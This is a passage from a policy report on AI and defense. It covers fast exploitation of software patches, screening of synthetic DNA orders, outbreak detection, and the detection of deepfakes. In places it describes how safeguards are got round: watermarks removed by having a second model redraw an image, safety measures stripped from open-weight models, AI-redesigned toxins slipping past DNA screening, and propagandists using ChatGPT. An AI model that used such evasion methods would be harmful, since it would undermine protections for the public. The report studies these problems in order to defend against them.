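If attackers need a month to turn a patch into a working exploit, the fast firm has almost no systems still exposed by then, while the slow organization has half. If AI cuts that time to a week, the fast firm has a fifth of its systems exposed and the slow organization has 85 percent.

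If it takes them a single day, both firms are in trouble. The fast firm would have to patch half of its remaining systems every six hours to cut its exposure to 6 percent by the end of that day. On December 1, 2026, after two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, the NCSC advised organizations to connect less equipment to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

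The formula understates exposure for organizations with old equipment because it assumes that every system eventually gets the patch. If a tenth of an organization's machines can't take updates, exposure never falls below 10 percent unless the organization replaces or disconnects them.

### Organizations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many defenders don't respond to new threats, though most writing about AI and cyber conflict assumes they do. A British government survey they cite found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication. Murphy and Stone call such laggards "trailing-edge organizations" and think their neglect used to be a fairly sensible gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets.

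The gamble is getting worse because AI can make attacks cheaper. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of extracting a $20,000 ransom from a small firm, for an expected gain of $1,000. If the attack takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time, it isn't worth attempting. If an AI agent can do it for $200, the firm becomes worth attacking even though it hasn't changed anything, and so do thousands of similar firms.

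A burst of discoveries by defenders can help organizations that patch quickly but temporarily put slow ones in more danger. Suppose defenders publish patches for 100 flaws, ten of which attackers would have found by themselves. A firm that installs every patch at once removes ten threats. One that waits two months spends that time exposed to 100 flaws that attackers can look up, instead of ten. Keeping the flaws secret isn't a good answer, since attackers have AI too, and the more of the 100 they would have found anyway, the less harm publishing does.

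That burst is under way. The Record reported that the NCSC's chief technology officer told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave." The Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most web servers, received more than 1,000 security patches in October, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new flaw records by November 9, or about 300 a day. Each organization has to work out which records apply to the software it runs.

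Evidence from real attacks mostly supports Murphy and Stone. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that on November 24 the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers used cheap open models, or illegally resold access to better ones, with hacking tools originally built for testing defenses. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems that lacked security updates.

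None of the weaknesses these attackers used was new, however, and the agency thinks good basic practice would have prevented nearly all of what it has seen. One of its examples is a forgotten access key, which no patch can fix. Three weeks earlier, British officials had said the surge in newly discovered flaws hadn't yet brought a matching rise in exploitation. So far the attackers seem to be exploiting old weaknesses faster rather than using the sort of flaw that Mythos finds. This puts neglected systems at greater risk, but it also means much of the remedy is already known and fairly cheap.

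Slow organizations get some protection from large firms. One that keeps its records with a big cloud company gets that company's patches automatically. Murphy and Stone accept this but point out that many customers also run software of their own that nobody else will patch. The NCSC adds that the current tools are noisy, so they are easy to detect, but warns that later ones may not be. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

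### Hurried patches and shared code

Installing patches faster is also risky, because a bad patch can stop a working system. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The update was meant to help CrowdStrike's software recognize new attacks, not to repair a flaw, but a bad patch sent to every machine at once could do the same kind of damage.

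As a precaution, organizations usually install a patch on a few systems, watch them for a day or two and then update the rest. This worked well when attackers needed weeks to exploit a patched flaw. If they need only a day, an organization has to weigh the small chance that a faulty patch causes an outage on all its systems against the growing chance of a break-in on those still waiting for the update.

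AI can write patches quickly, but the patches can add new security flaws, according to a Hacker News report on work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode. Checking only that the original exploit no longer works won't reveal a new flaw elsewhere. If the same model writes, reviews and repairs the code, a mistake it tends to overlook could survive all three steps.

Shared software is another source of common-cause failure. The wolfSSL flaw put billions of devices at risk at once, much as a vibration problem in one kill vehicle put every interceptor of that design in doubt. Sharing also makes a repair more valuable, because one fix can serve all of those devices. Organizations that write their own encryption instead of using a popular library avoid the library's flaws, but nobody else will be looking for flaws in their code.

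### Whether the flaws run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that heavy searching for flaws eventually favors defenders, but their argument depends on a program having a limited number of flaws. Murphy and Stone accept the argument for a system that doesn't change, but add that most systems do. Programmers add features, suppliers change the code that programs rely on, and repairs introduce new flaws.

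A simple calculation shows what this does to the number of flaws:

flaws next month = flaws now × (1 − share removed each month) + new flaws added

The total number of flaws in a program levels off when maintainers remove as many each month as programmers add. That level equals the number of new flaws a month divided by the share removed each month. A program that gains 20 flaws a month and loses a tenth of its total levels off at 200. Suppose its programmers start using AI and write three times as much code with the same rate of mistakes. The program now gains 60 flaws a month and levels off at 600. If AI also doubles the share that maintainers remove, to a fifth, the total levels off at 300, still more than before AI. Maintainers would have to remove 30 percent a month to get back to 200.

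Nobody has good measurements of either rate for most software. The Hacker News quotes a finding that roughly 44 percent of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk. Without the same figure for human programmers, this doesn't show that AI makes more mistakes per line than they do. But AI now writes so much code that even a lower rate of mistakes could leave more flaws in total.

Firefox's example suggests that large programs still have many flaws left to find. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a weaker Anthropic model found 22 flaws in two weeks earlier in 2026. Mythos then found 271 more. If most of those were already present during the first search, that search caught at most 22 of 293, or about 8 percent, and it would be surprising if the second caught everything.

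In curl, by contrast, the first Mythos scan found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. The maintainers later confirmed six more flaws, also minor. curl is much smaller than a browser and unusually well maintained, so it may show what a program looks like when serious flaws are getting scarce, though the searches have still found minor ones.

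Defenders can also reduce the number of new flaws. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to catch many of them before a program is released, when a fix requires no patch and gives attackers nothing to study. Anthropic's open-source fund also supports the more ambitious approach of removing whole classes of flaws at once. Most of the flaws with public records on the company's dashboard involve memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for data. C allows these errors, and newer languages prevent most of them. Rewriting old C programs by hand would take many years. AI could make that much quicker, but someone would have to test each new version thoroughly, and every device running the old one would still need the update.

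## AI for detecting and containing biological threats

Biological defenses usually can't be copied like a software patch, because someone has to make vaccine, install air filters or carry samples to a laboratory. AI can speed up the parts of this work that involve information, but it helps much less with the rest. Biological defense has one large advantage over missile defense. It can let many infections through and still succeed, because an epidemic dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average.

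The defense begins well before anyone is ill, with the companies that make DNA to order.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A researcher who needs a particular gene usually sends its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. Before making the DNA, the company can check whether the sequence resembles a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes DNA synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule.

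The American government first published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. Edward You, who helped draft it for the FBI, writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the group was better at working out what people were ordering than at understanding their intent. AI now helps with assessing intent. A reviewer has to look up a customer's publications, employer and any sanctions, which costs about $14.04 per customer. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites a study that found AI assistance cut this to $1.18 with accuracy at least as good. The saving matters because screening earns a company nothing, and competitors who skip it can charge less.

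Checking the sequence is a discrimination problem much like the one in midcourse missile defense. Most programs look for similarity to known threats. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, this approach flags some harmless sequences because they come from a regulated organism, and can miss dangerous ones that don't resemble known threats. Dangerous orders are also so rare that nearly every alarm is false, even from a good program. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told Science News, in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins.

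### A test with 76,000 designs

AI tools can now design proteins that differ a good deal from any natural one. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether the screening programs would recognize a known toxin after such a tool redesigned it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) answered this question in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* that October.

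The team told Microsoft in an interview that it started with 72 proteins of concern, made up of 62 toxins and ten viral proteins. It used publicly available design tools to produce about 76,000 altered versions. It then predicted each version's shape by computer, because a protein that keeps its shape is more likely to keep working. The team also ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening programs.

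The programs caught nearly all the original proteins but differed widely on the altered ones. Two did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most through, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. Ticong's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025) gives a detection rate of about 23 percent for one program, presumably the weakest.

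Suppliers then updated three of the four programs. Ticong puts average detection after the update at 72 percent, while Science News reports that the programs missed only about 3 percent. The first figure seems to cover all the altered versions, including many that would probably never fold properly, and the second only those most likely to work. The second is the better guide to safety if the computer correctly predicted which ones would work.

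Nobody made any of these proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Natalio Krasnogor, a synthetic biologist at Newcastle University, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that turning a sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Most of the 72 proteins are poisons, which can't spread from person to person. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the screening programs than about pandemic risk.

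Later work has been mostly reassuring about today's tools. A laboratory study involving Wittmann used altered versions of harmless proteins and found that current design tools may not be good enough to preserve a protein's function while disguising it from the updated screening programs. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reported that the updated programs held up under a harder test, though two of the four needed further work first. But the researchers also expect these programs to fail if future tools can design working proteins that barely resemble known threats. Screening would then have to predict what a sequence does, and no program that can do this is ready for use.

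The fix also took far longer than a software patch. The team worked for ten months before distributing it to DNA companies, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, while the systems in DARPA's contest repaired programs in 45 minutes on average. Some of the delay came from organizing the first effort of this kind, so the next could be quicker. Horvitz hopes screening updates will eventually be as routine as Windows updates, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. But assessing a biological risk can still take weeks or months, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

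### Getting more companies to screen

Better screening software does nothing at a company that doesn't use it. IFP counts roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA worldwide, and many still screen poorly or not at all. Suppose a buyer picks a provider without knowing which ones screen. The chance of stopping a dangerous order is then:

chance of stopping the order = share of providers that screen × chance that a screen catches it

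If 80 percent of providers screen orders and screening catches nine in ten dangerous ones, the chance of catching a dangerous order is 72 percent. If only half of providers screen, it is 45 percent. IFP's model also accounts for buyers who are deterred, or who try again and get reported. In that model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent has almost no benefit, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 percent.

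This depends on buyers not knowing who screens, much as defending only some missile silos depends on hiding which ones the interceptors will protect. IFP cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars, as evidence. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. The example is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because car thieves want to make money and avoid arrest, and someone planning mass murder may care about neither.

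On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced its DNA screening framework with a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check orders and customers, keep records and report suspicious requests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening programs by simulating attacks on them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding.

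The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of the policy by 王 (2026), Drew Endy of Stanford notes that NIST also has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding.

American rules can reach some foreign companies that want American customers. IFP found a German provider that had already adopted a better screening program for this reason, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks this effect could spread screening without a treaty. But about a third of gene-length providers are in China, and reaching IFP's 80 percent target would be very hard without many of them.

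### Safeguards on AI models

AI developers can also make their models less useful to someone planning an attack. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and sometimes leave pathogen data out of training. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The companies' tests neither showed nor ruled out that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon.

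The discrimination problem is harder for these filters than for DNA companies. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, and the model usually can't check who is asking. Strict filters therefore obstruct useful medical work, but loosening them may help an attacker.

Safeguards also cover only some of the available systems. Users can strip them from open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Most specialized tools for designing proteins and other biological material have none. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguard.

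Some newer proposals would act earlier or later in the process. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins wants to restrict access to the small share of biological data that would give a model the most dangerous skills, and leave the rest open. Google DeepMind has built a trial system, SynthID Bio, that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without harming their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as an aid to DNA companies. A mark could help a company trace an unfamiliar design to a tool whose developer takes precautions. The company could infer little from a missing mark, since other tools don't add one.

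### Detecting an outbreak early

If these barriers fail, or a new disease arises naturally, the next task is to detect the outbreak. Many viruses pass from infected people into sewage, so a city can look for an outbreak without testing anyone. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage, although nobody there had been reported paralyzed, and they offered young children an extra vaccine dose. In January 2025 researchers found measles virus in Houston sewage they had collected more than a week before the city confirmed two cases.

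Conventional sewage tests look for viruses chosen in advance. Sequencing can instead read fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, most of which comes from ordinary bacteria. AI can help pick out any fragments that seem to come from a new or altered virus. It can also search clinic records for unusual clusters of symptoms. According to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, designed proteins that stick to a pathogen could also help by concentrating it in a sample, making it easier to detect.

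Suppose each infected person infects three others, and each round of infection takes five days. Starting from one case, a round reaches 100 new infections after about 21 days and 1,000 after about 31. A system that detects the outbreak at 100 new infections per round instead of 1,000 is ten times as sensitive and gives about ten days' more warning.

But all of that gain disappears if the samples wait ten days for a laboratory. The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Better software wouldn't settle which laboratory should test the material or who should respond.

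### Vaccines and drugs

Researchers have already used AI to design proteins that bind to influenza viruses and to the virus that causes COVID-19, which is a first step toward drugs that block them. Bengio and colleagues think using AI for detection, vaccines and drugs is likely to be a key part of the response to biological threats, especially since current safeguards are limited.

Vaccine design, however, was a small part of the delay during the COVID-19 pandemic. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18. A program that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days, less than 1 percent of the 342 days between the genome's release and authorization.

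Most of the rest went on trials and manufacturing. AI might shorten the trials indirectly by picking better candidates, so that fewer fail, but researchers still have to watch for side effects and wait for enough people to be exposed to the disease. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would require work on related viruses before the outbreak, and factories prepared to switch to the new vaccine.

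Vaccination can also be slow after a vaccine is authorized. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccination, even though the rollout was the fastest in history. Local approvals and public reluctance can delay vaccination even after factories have made the doses. The shortage resembles that of THAAD interceptors, except that a vaccinated person usually keeps some protection against the next exposure.

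### Masks, filters and germicidal light

Masks, air filters and germicidal lamps can reduce the spread of an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. A filter traps particles of a given size whatever virus they carry. Far-ultraviolet lamps are one of the tools Pannu recommends. They inactivate viruses and bacteria in the air at wavelengths that penetrate human skin only slightly, so people can stay in the room. Researchers are still studying long-term exposure and the ozone the lamps produce.

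The benefit of cleaner air is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose ventilation replaces the air in a room twice an hour, and a filter then cleans the equivalent of four more roomfuls. Air cleaning triples, so the amount of virus lingering in the room falls to about a third. The effect on the whole epidemic is smaller:

overall cut = share of infections that happen in protected places × cut in those places

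If half of all infections come from lingering air in rooms with these filters, cutting those infections by two thirds reduces the total by a third. The filters do little about a cough at close range. Masks can help there, but people take them off to eat and seldom wear them at home. If people wear masks where half of infections happen, and the masks prevent 60 percent of those, they reduce the total by 30 percent.

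AI adds least to the air filtration part of the defense. It could help design better filter materials or run a building's ventilation more efficiently, but most of the work is buying, installing and maintaining the equipment. Air filters are one of Vitalik Buterin's examples of d/acc.

### Why partial protection can be enough

Epidemiologists use R0 for the average number of people each case infects when nobody has immunity and nobody takes precautions. An epidemic shrinks when:

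R0 × (1 − reduction) < 1

If R0 is 3, the defense has to prevent more than two thirds of infections. Suppose masks cut transmission by 30 percent, cleaner air by 30 percent, and isolating people who test positive by 35 percent. If these effects are independent, the remaining transmission is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.65, or about 32 percent of the original level.

| Measures in use | New infections per case |
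|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| Isolation only (35%) | 1.95 |
| Masks and cleaner air (30% each) | 1.47 |
| All three | 0.96 |
| All three, with isolation at 30% | 1.03 |

None of the three would stop the epidemic alone, but together they bring it just below the threshold. A slightly less effective isolation program would let the epidemic grow again. At a reproduction number of 0.96, new infections would take about 15 rounds to halve, or about 76 days if each round lasts five days. A fourth independent cut of 30 percent would shorten that to about nine days.

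The assumption of independence matters as much here as it does for interceptors. Suppose each measure completely protects its users, who make up 30, 30 and 35 percent of the population. If the same cautious people use all three, only 35 percent have any protection and each case still infects 1.95 others. Filters in schools, offices and trains avoid part of this problem because they also protect people who take no precautions.

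If three layers of defense have a 30, 30 and 35 percent chance of stopping a single nuclear missile aimed at a city, the leakage formula gives the warhead a 32 percent chance of getting through and destroying the city. The same leakage ends the epidemic, because a virus has to keep infecting new people to survive, and the defense gets another chance to stop it each time it spreads.

Partial protection also reduces the number of people who need to be vaccinated. If R0 is 3 and a vaccine prevents 80 percent of transmission, a city has to vaccinate 83 percent of its people to bring the reproduction number down to 1. If masks and cleaner air have already reduced it to 1.47, vaccinating 40 percent is enough. In a city of a million, that means 400,000 people instead of 830,000, which could save months if doses are scarce.

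### The five questions for biological defense

The threshold helps only after an outbreak has begun, and the earlier defenses have much less room for error. The table applies the five questions to screening, vaccines and passive protection (masks, filters and lamps).

| Question | DNA-order screening | Vaccines | Passive protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the defender reuse it at no cost? | Nearly, since software can check many orders | No, each person needs doses | Filters and lamps work for years with upkeep; masks wear out |
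| Must it tell threats from harmless things? | Yes | Yes, developers must first identify the pathogen | No |
| How much leakage can the defender tolerate? | Very little if the order could lead to an epidemic | Some, if infections keep shrinking | Some, if infections keep shrinking |
| Can anyone test it realistically? | Yes, with simulated orders, though not against future designs | Yes, but trials take months | Yes, against ordinary colds and flu |
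| How fast can the attacker adapt? | As fast as design tools improve | A new strain may escape an existing vaccine | Slowly, because filtering works on particles of any kind |

Unlike the damage from a missed warhead, which is limited to one city, a contagious virus can eventually spread from one missed release to every city. The acceptable miss rate for screening therefore depends on how well other defenses limit the spread. If a country's ordinary precautions already kept each case from infecting more than one other person, a dangerous order that screening missed would probably lead to a small outbreak. No country's precautions come close to that for a virus with an R0 of 3.

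Passive protection does best in the table, but air filters don't stop diseases that spread through food, water or insects. They are also most useful if installed before an outbreak. Their cost is easier to justify than that of interceptors because cleaner air prevents ordinary respiratory illness every winter, even if no attack comes.

### Whether attackers have the advantage now

Several specialists think attackers are ahead. IFP expects a dangerous period in which the ability to engineer pathogens spreads faster than vaccines and protective equipment. Materials to reconstruct one small viral genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and less than $1,000 today. Practical knowledge is also getting easier to find. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

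An attacker could also create a disease worse than any natural one. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that people already make many materials stronger than anything in nature. He worries that AI could help even a country like Russia make pathogens that are similarly beyond what nature produces.

The usual reply is that biology is hard. Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the 2025 study, pointed out in the Microsoft interview that a biological design does no harm until someone produces it. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. But few people have had the necessary skills, and AI might supply them. Evidence that it does is mixed. Early experiments found that AI helped novices little or no more than the internet did. A later one found that a model without safeguards helped substantially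 with tasks meant to stand in for parts of weapon-making, though success at those tasks doesn't show that a novice could complete a weapon.

A government with its own laboratories doesn't have to buy DNA from a company that screens orders. According to Ticong, Endy has warned that too much attention to flaws in screening software could distract from secret state weapons programs. A government does have reason to hesitate before releasing a contagious disease, because it could spread back to its own people, but that reason is weaker if the government has a vaccine or believes it can control the outbreak.

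You replies differently, arguing that AI's uses in biological defense deserve at least as much attention as its threats. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, also quoted by 王, would put more money into vaccines and hospital readiness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Neither argument shows that defenders are ahead today. IFP expects that if an attack came soon, the response would look much like 2020, with lockdowns until vaccines arrived.

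Attackers seem to have an advantage, but a less fixed one than in boost-phase missile defense, because air filters work almost as well against newly designed pathogens. Defenders are limited mainly because most buildings don't yet have enough clean air, and equipping them will take years even if AI speeds up every other part of the response.

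## AI against deception and manipulation

Epistemic defense means protecting people's ability to form accurate beliefs. An air filter can trap a virus that nobody has identified, but nothing comparable works on lies, because someone first has to decide that a statement is false. AI can help an attacker make a video of a speech that nobody gave, and it can help a viewer find out whether the speech took place.

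Defenders have four main methods. Detectors examine pictures, recordings or text for signs that AI made them. Watermarks are hidden marks that an AI tool adds to whatever it produces. Provenance is a verifiable record of where content came from and how it has changed, which lets honest people prove that their material is genuine. Fact-checking, by AI or by users writing notes, checks whether a claim is true, regardless of who or what produced it.

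### What an alert is worth

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine items, and that one item in 1,000 on a platform is fake. Among a million items there are 1,000 fakes, and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,000 genuine items, or 9,990:

share of alerts that are correct = 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) = about 9%

More than nine in ten alerts would be accusations against something genuine.

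Real detectors do worse. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as supposed evidence of news events, and on 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Google's general-purpose model Gemini-3.8-Flash did best overall, catching 60 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6 percent of the photographs. B-Free, the best of the ten programs built to find visual traces of AI, caught 36 percent and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent. The table applies the same calculation to all three.

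| Share of items that are fake | Correct alerts, hypothetical detector | Correct alerts, Gemini-3.8-Flash | Correct alerts, B-Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 28% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 81% | 56% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 97% | 92% |

A platform that scanned everything would be in the top row. A newsroom that checks only pictures it has reason to doubt is nearer the bottom. Even a mediocre detector's alerts are usually right there, but the newsroom would still miss many fakes.

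### Detectors and new generators

Detectors learn from examples, so they tend to fail on content from tools that didn't exist when they were trained. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on five-second silent clips of one person speaking, 271 of them real and 2,420 made by seven recent video generators. Each detector's score was how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best detector scored about 70 percent. Another scored 94 percent on an older collection of face-swap videos but 50 percent on the new clips.

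People also had trouble with the new fakes, catching 52.6 percent of them in 232 sessions, mostly with students at technical universities. They did better than guessing, since they called only 24 percent of the real clips fake, although the paper calls their result near chance. But they called only 25 percent of one generator's clips fake, almost the same rate as for real footage. Several detectors did fairly well on that generator, so they evidently used traces that people can't see.

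Retraining detectors helps, but unevenly. After Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one generator, it scored at least 93 on three commercial generators it had not been trained on, but its score on a fourth did not improve. Retraining on a different generator's clips made it slightly worse on average. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, report that regular updates raised their system's score on video from unfamiliar generators from 86 to 94 percent. They work for BitMind, which runs the system, but they have published their test software so that others can check the results.

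A detector can also specialize in one person. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) describes a system that learns how a particular person's face moves during speech. It averaged 94 percent on fakes of three well-known people made with OpenAI's Sora 2, which defeated earlier detectors. The system could protect a president or a celebrity, but it needs real footage of the person to learn from.

Combining detectors helps less than one might hope, because they tend to miss the same fakes. When Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors, 37 percent of the fakes got past at least 18 of the detectors. If the misses had been independent, the figure would have been about 12 percent. Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and rejected the edited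 version.

Telling fake recordings from real ones is much like picking out a warhead among decoys. It includes a form of antisimulation, which in missile defense means disguising a warhead as a decoy, because someone caught in a genuine recording can say it is fake. Better fakes make that excuse more believable, and so does a detector's false alarm, since a politician facing a real video needs only one program that flags it as fake.

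### Marks that an editor can remove

Watermarking gives the detector something definite to look for. The AI tool makes changes across an image that are too small to notice but form a pattern that a matching program can detect. Google's SynthID does this for images made with Gemini.

The pattern has to survive whatever happens to the image afterward. Copying and compression are fairly easy to plan for, but an attacker can also have a second AI model redraw the picture, which can remove the pattern while leaving the picture looking almost the same. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues (2024) that such attacks can remove invisible marks made by changing pixels.

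Newer watermarks hold up better. *SERUM* (2026) tested its own design with the detector set to raise false alarms on 1 percent of unmarked images. The detector still found the mark in more than 99 percent of images after mild redrawing, about 90 percent after heavier redrawing, and 58 percent after the most destructive attack. That attack appears to be one *WaveMark* (2026) also describes, in which a video model treats the image as the first frame of a film and predicts the next frame.

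A watermark that survives 58 percent of the time would be useful against careless users, and most people who share AI pictures probably never try to remove one. But a determined propagandist can use a tool that adds no mark. Bengio and colleagues point out that watermarks are particularly weak for open-weight models, because users can alter them. They also warn that skilled attackers can fool watermark detectors. If an attacker added a mark to a genuine photograph, the detector's result would help discredit the photograph.

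Even a mark that works helps only if it changes what viewers think. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning labels raised the share of AI-made videos that people identified correctly from 10.7 to just 21.6 percent.

### Signing what is genuine

Provenance avoids the contest between fakers and detectors. A camera can contain a secret key, a long number that never leaves the device. When someone takes a picture, the camera computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this camera signed this file. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. Editing software can add its own signed entry listing the changes.

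Better AI video doesn't help an attacker forge such a signature. The attacker would have to steal a key, break the cryptography, or point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake. A signature can't show whether a scene was staged or a caption is accurate. Signed files may also reveal who took a picture, which could endanger a witness.

Signatures help the people who use them from the start. A newspaper can prove that a disputed photograph came from its photographer's camera even if nobody else signs anything, provided readers have software that checks. But the absence of a signature means very little until almost everyone signs:

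share of unsigned items that are fake = fakes ÷ (fakes + unsigned genuine items)

Suppose none of the 1,000 fakes in the same million items are signed. If 10 percent of genuine items have signatures, about one unsigned item in 900 is fake, compared with one in 1,000 among all items. If 99 percent have them, 9,990 genuine items are still unsigned, and 9 percent of the unsigned items are fake. Near-universal adoption would therefore make a missing signature about as informative as an alert from the hypothetical detector. Old photographs, cheap phones and websites that strip out the signed record would keep adoption below that level.

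### Two campaigns that mostly used people

Detection, watermarks and provenance all deal with where content came from, but people can deceive others without faking a picture. Yu and colleagues had to exclude genuine photographs shared with a false date or description.

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published by OpenAI on October 8, 2026, shows how much deception can happen without AI-made content. It describes two propaganda campaigns that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines." The company said it had banned the accounts behind both. Antoniuk (2026) summarizes the findings in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

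The Russian operators tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America by setting up a fake research center that supposedly studied the Indian diaspora there. They hired local people who apparently didn't know who was behind it, and much of what the center published was their own research. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

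The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and midsize publications. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and pitches and to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

A perfect detector of AI-written text would have caught the comments, which hardly anyone read, but missed the employees' research. It might have flagged the articles, but many honest writers also use AI to improve their prose. The deception was in who the authors claimed to be. OpenAI could see this because the operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports. It will lose that advantage if the next group runs an open model on its own computers.

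The comments' failure fits a broader pattern. Bengio and colleagues note that distributing a message often costs more than writing it. If a propagandist spends $100 writing an article and $900 getting people to read it, free AI writing cuts the total cost by only 10 percent. They also report that only about 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated, though that share could be low partly because AI content is hard to recognize.

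### Experiments on changing minds

A long conversation with a chatbot may influence people more than a post they scroll past. The table shows some of the experiments Bengio and colleagues collected. Changes are in percentage points, usually of agreement with a statement.

| Subject | Participants | Format | Change with AI | Change with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories they believed | 2,190 | Three-turn conversation | 16.5 less belief | Not compared |
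| Political propaganda | 8,221 | Written text | 21.2 | 23 |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | Written text | 9 | 8 |
| Policy issues | 76,977 | Mostly conversation | 12 | Not compared |
| Trivia answers | 1,242 | Conversation | 17 | 9 |

The propaganda result is notable because the human comparison was real covert propaganda, and the AI text did almost as well.

The conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) is the best evidence that AI can correct false beliefs. GPT-4 argued with people about a conspiracy theory that mattered to them. One participant thought that burning jet fuel couldn't have melted the steel in the World Trade Center. The model replied that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius, well below its melting point, so it didn't need to melt for the towers to collapse. Participants' belief in their theories was still lower two months later, which suggests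 that they had changed their minds rather than been polite to the chatbot. But these people had agreed to take part in a study, and someone who distrusts AI companies may never start such a conversation.

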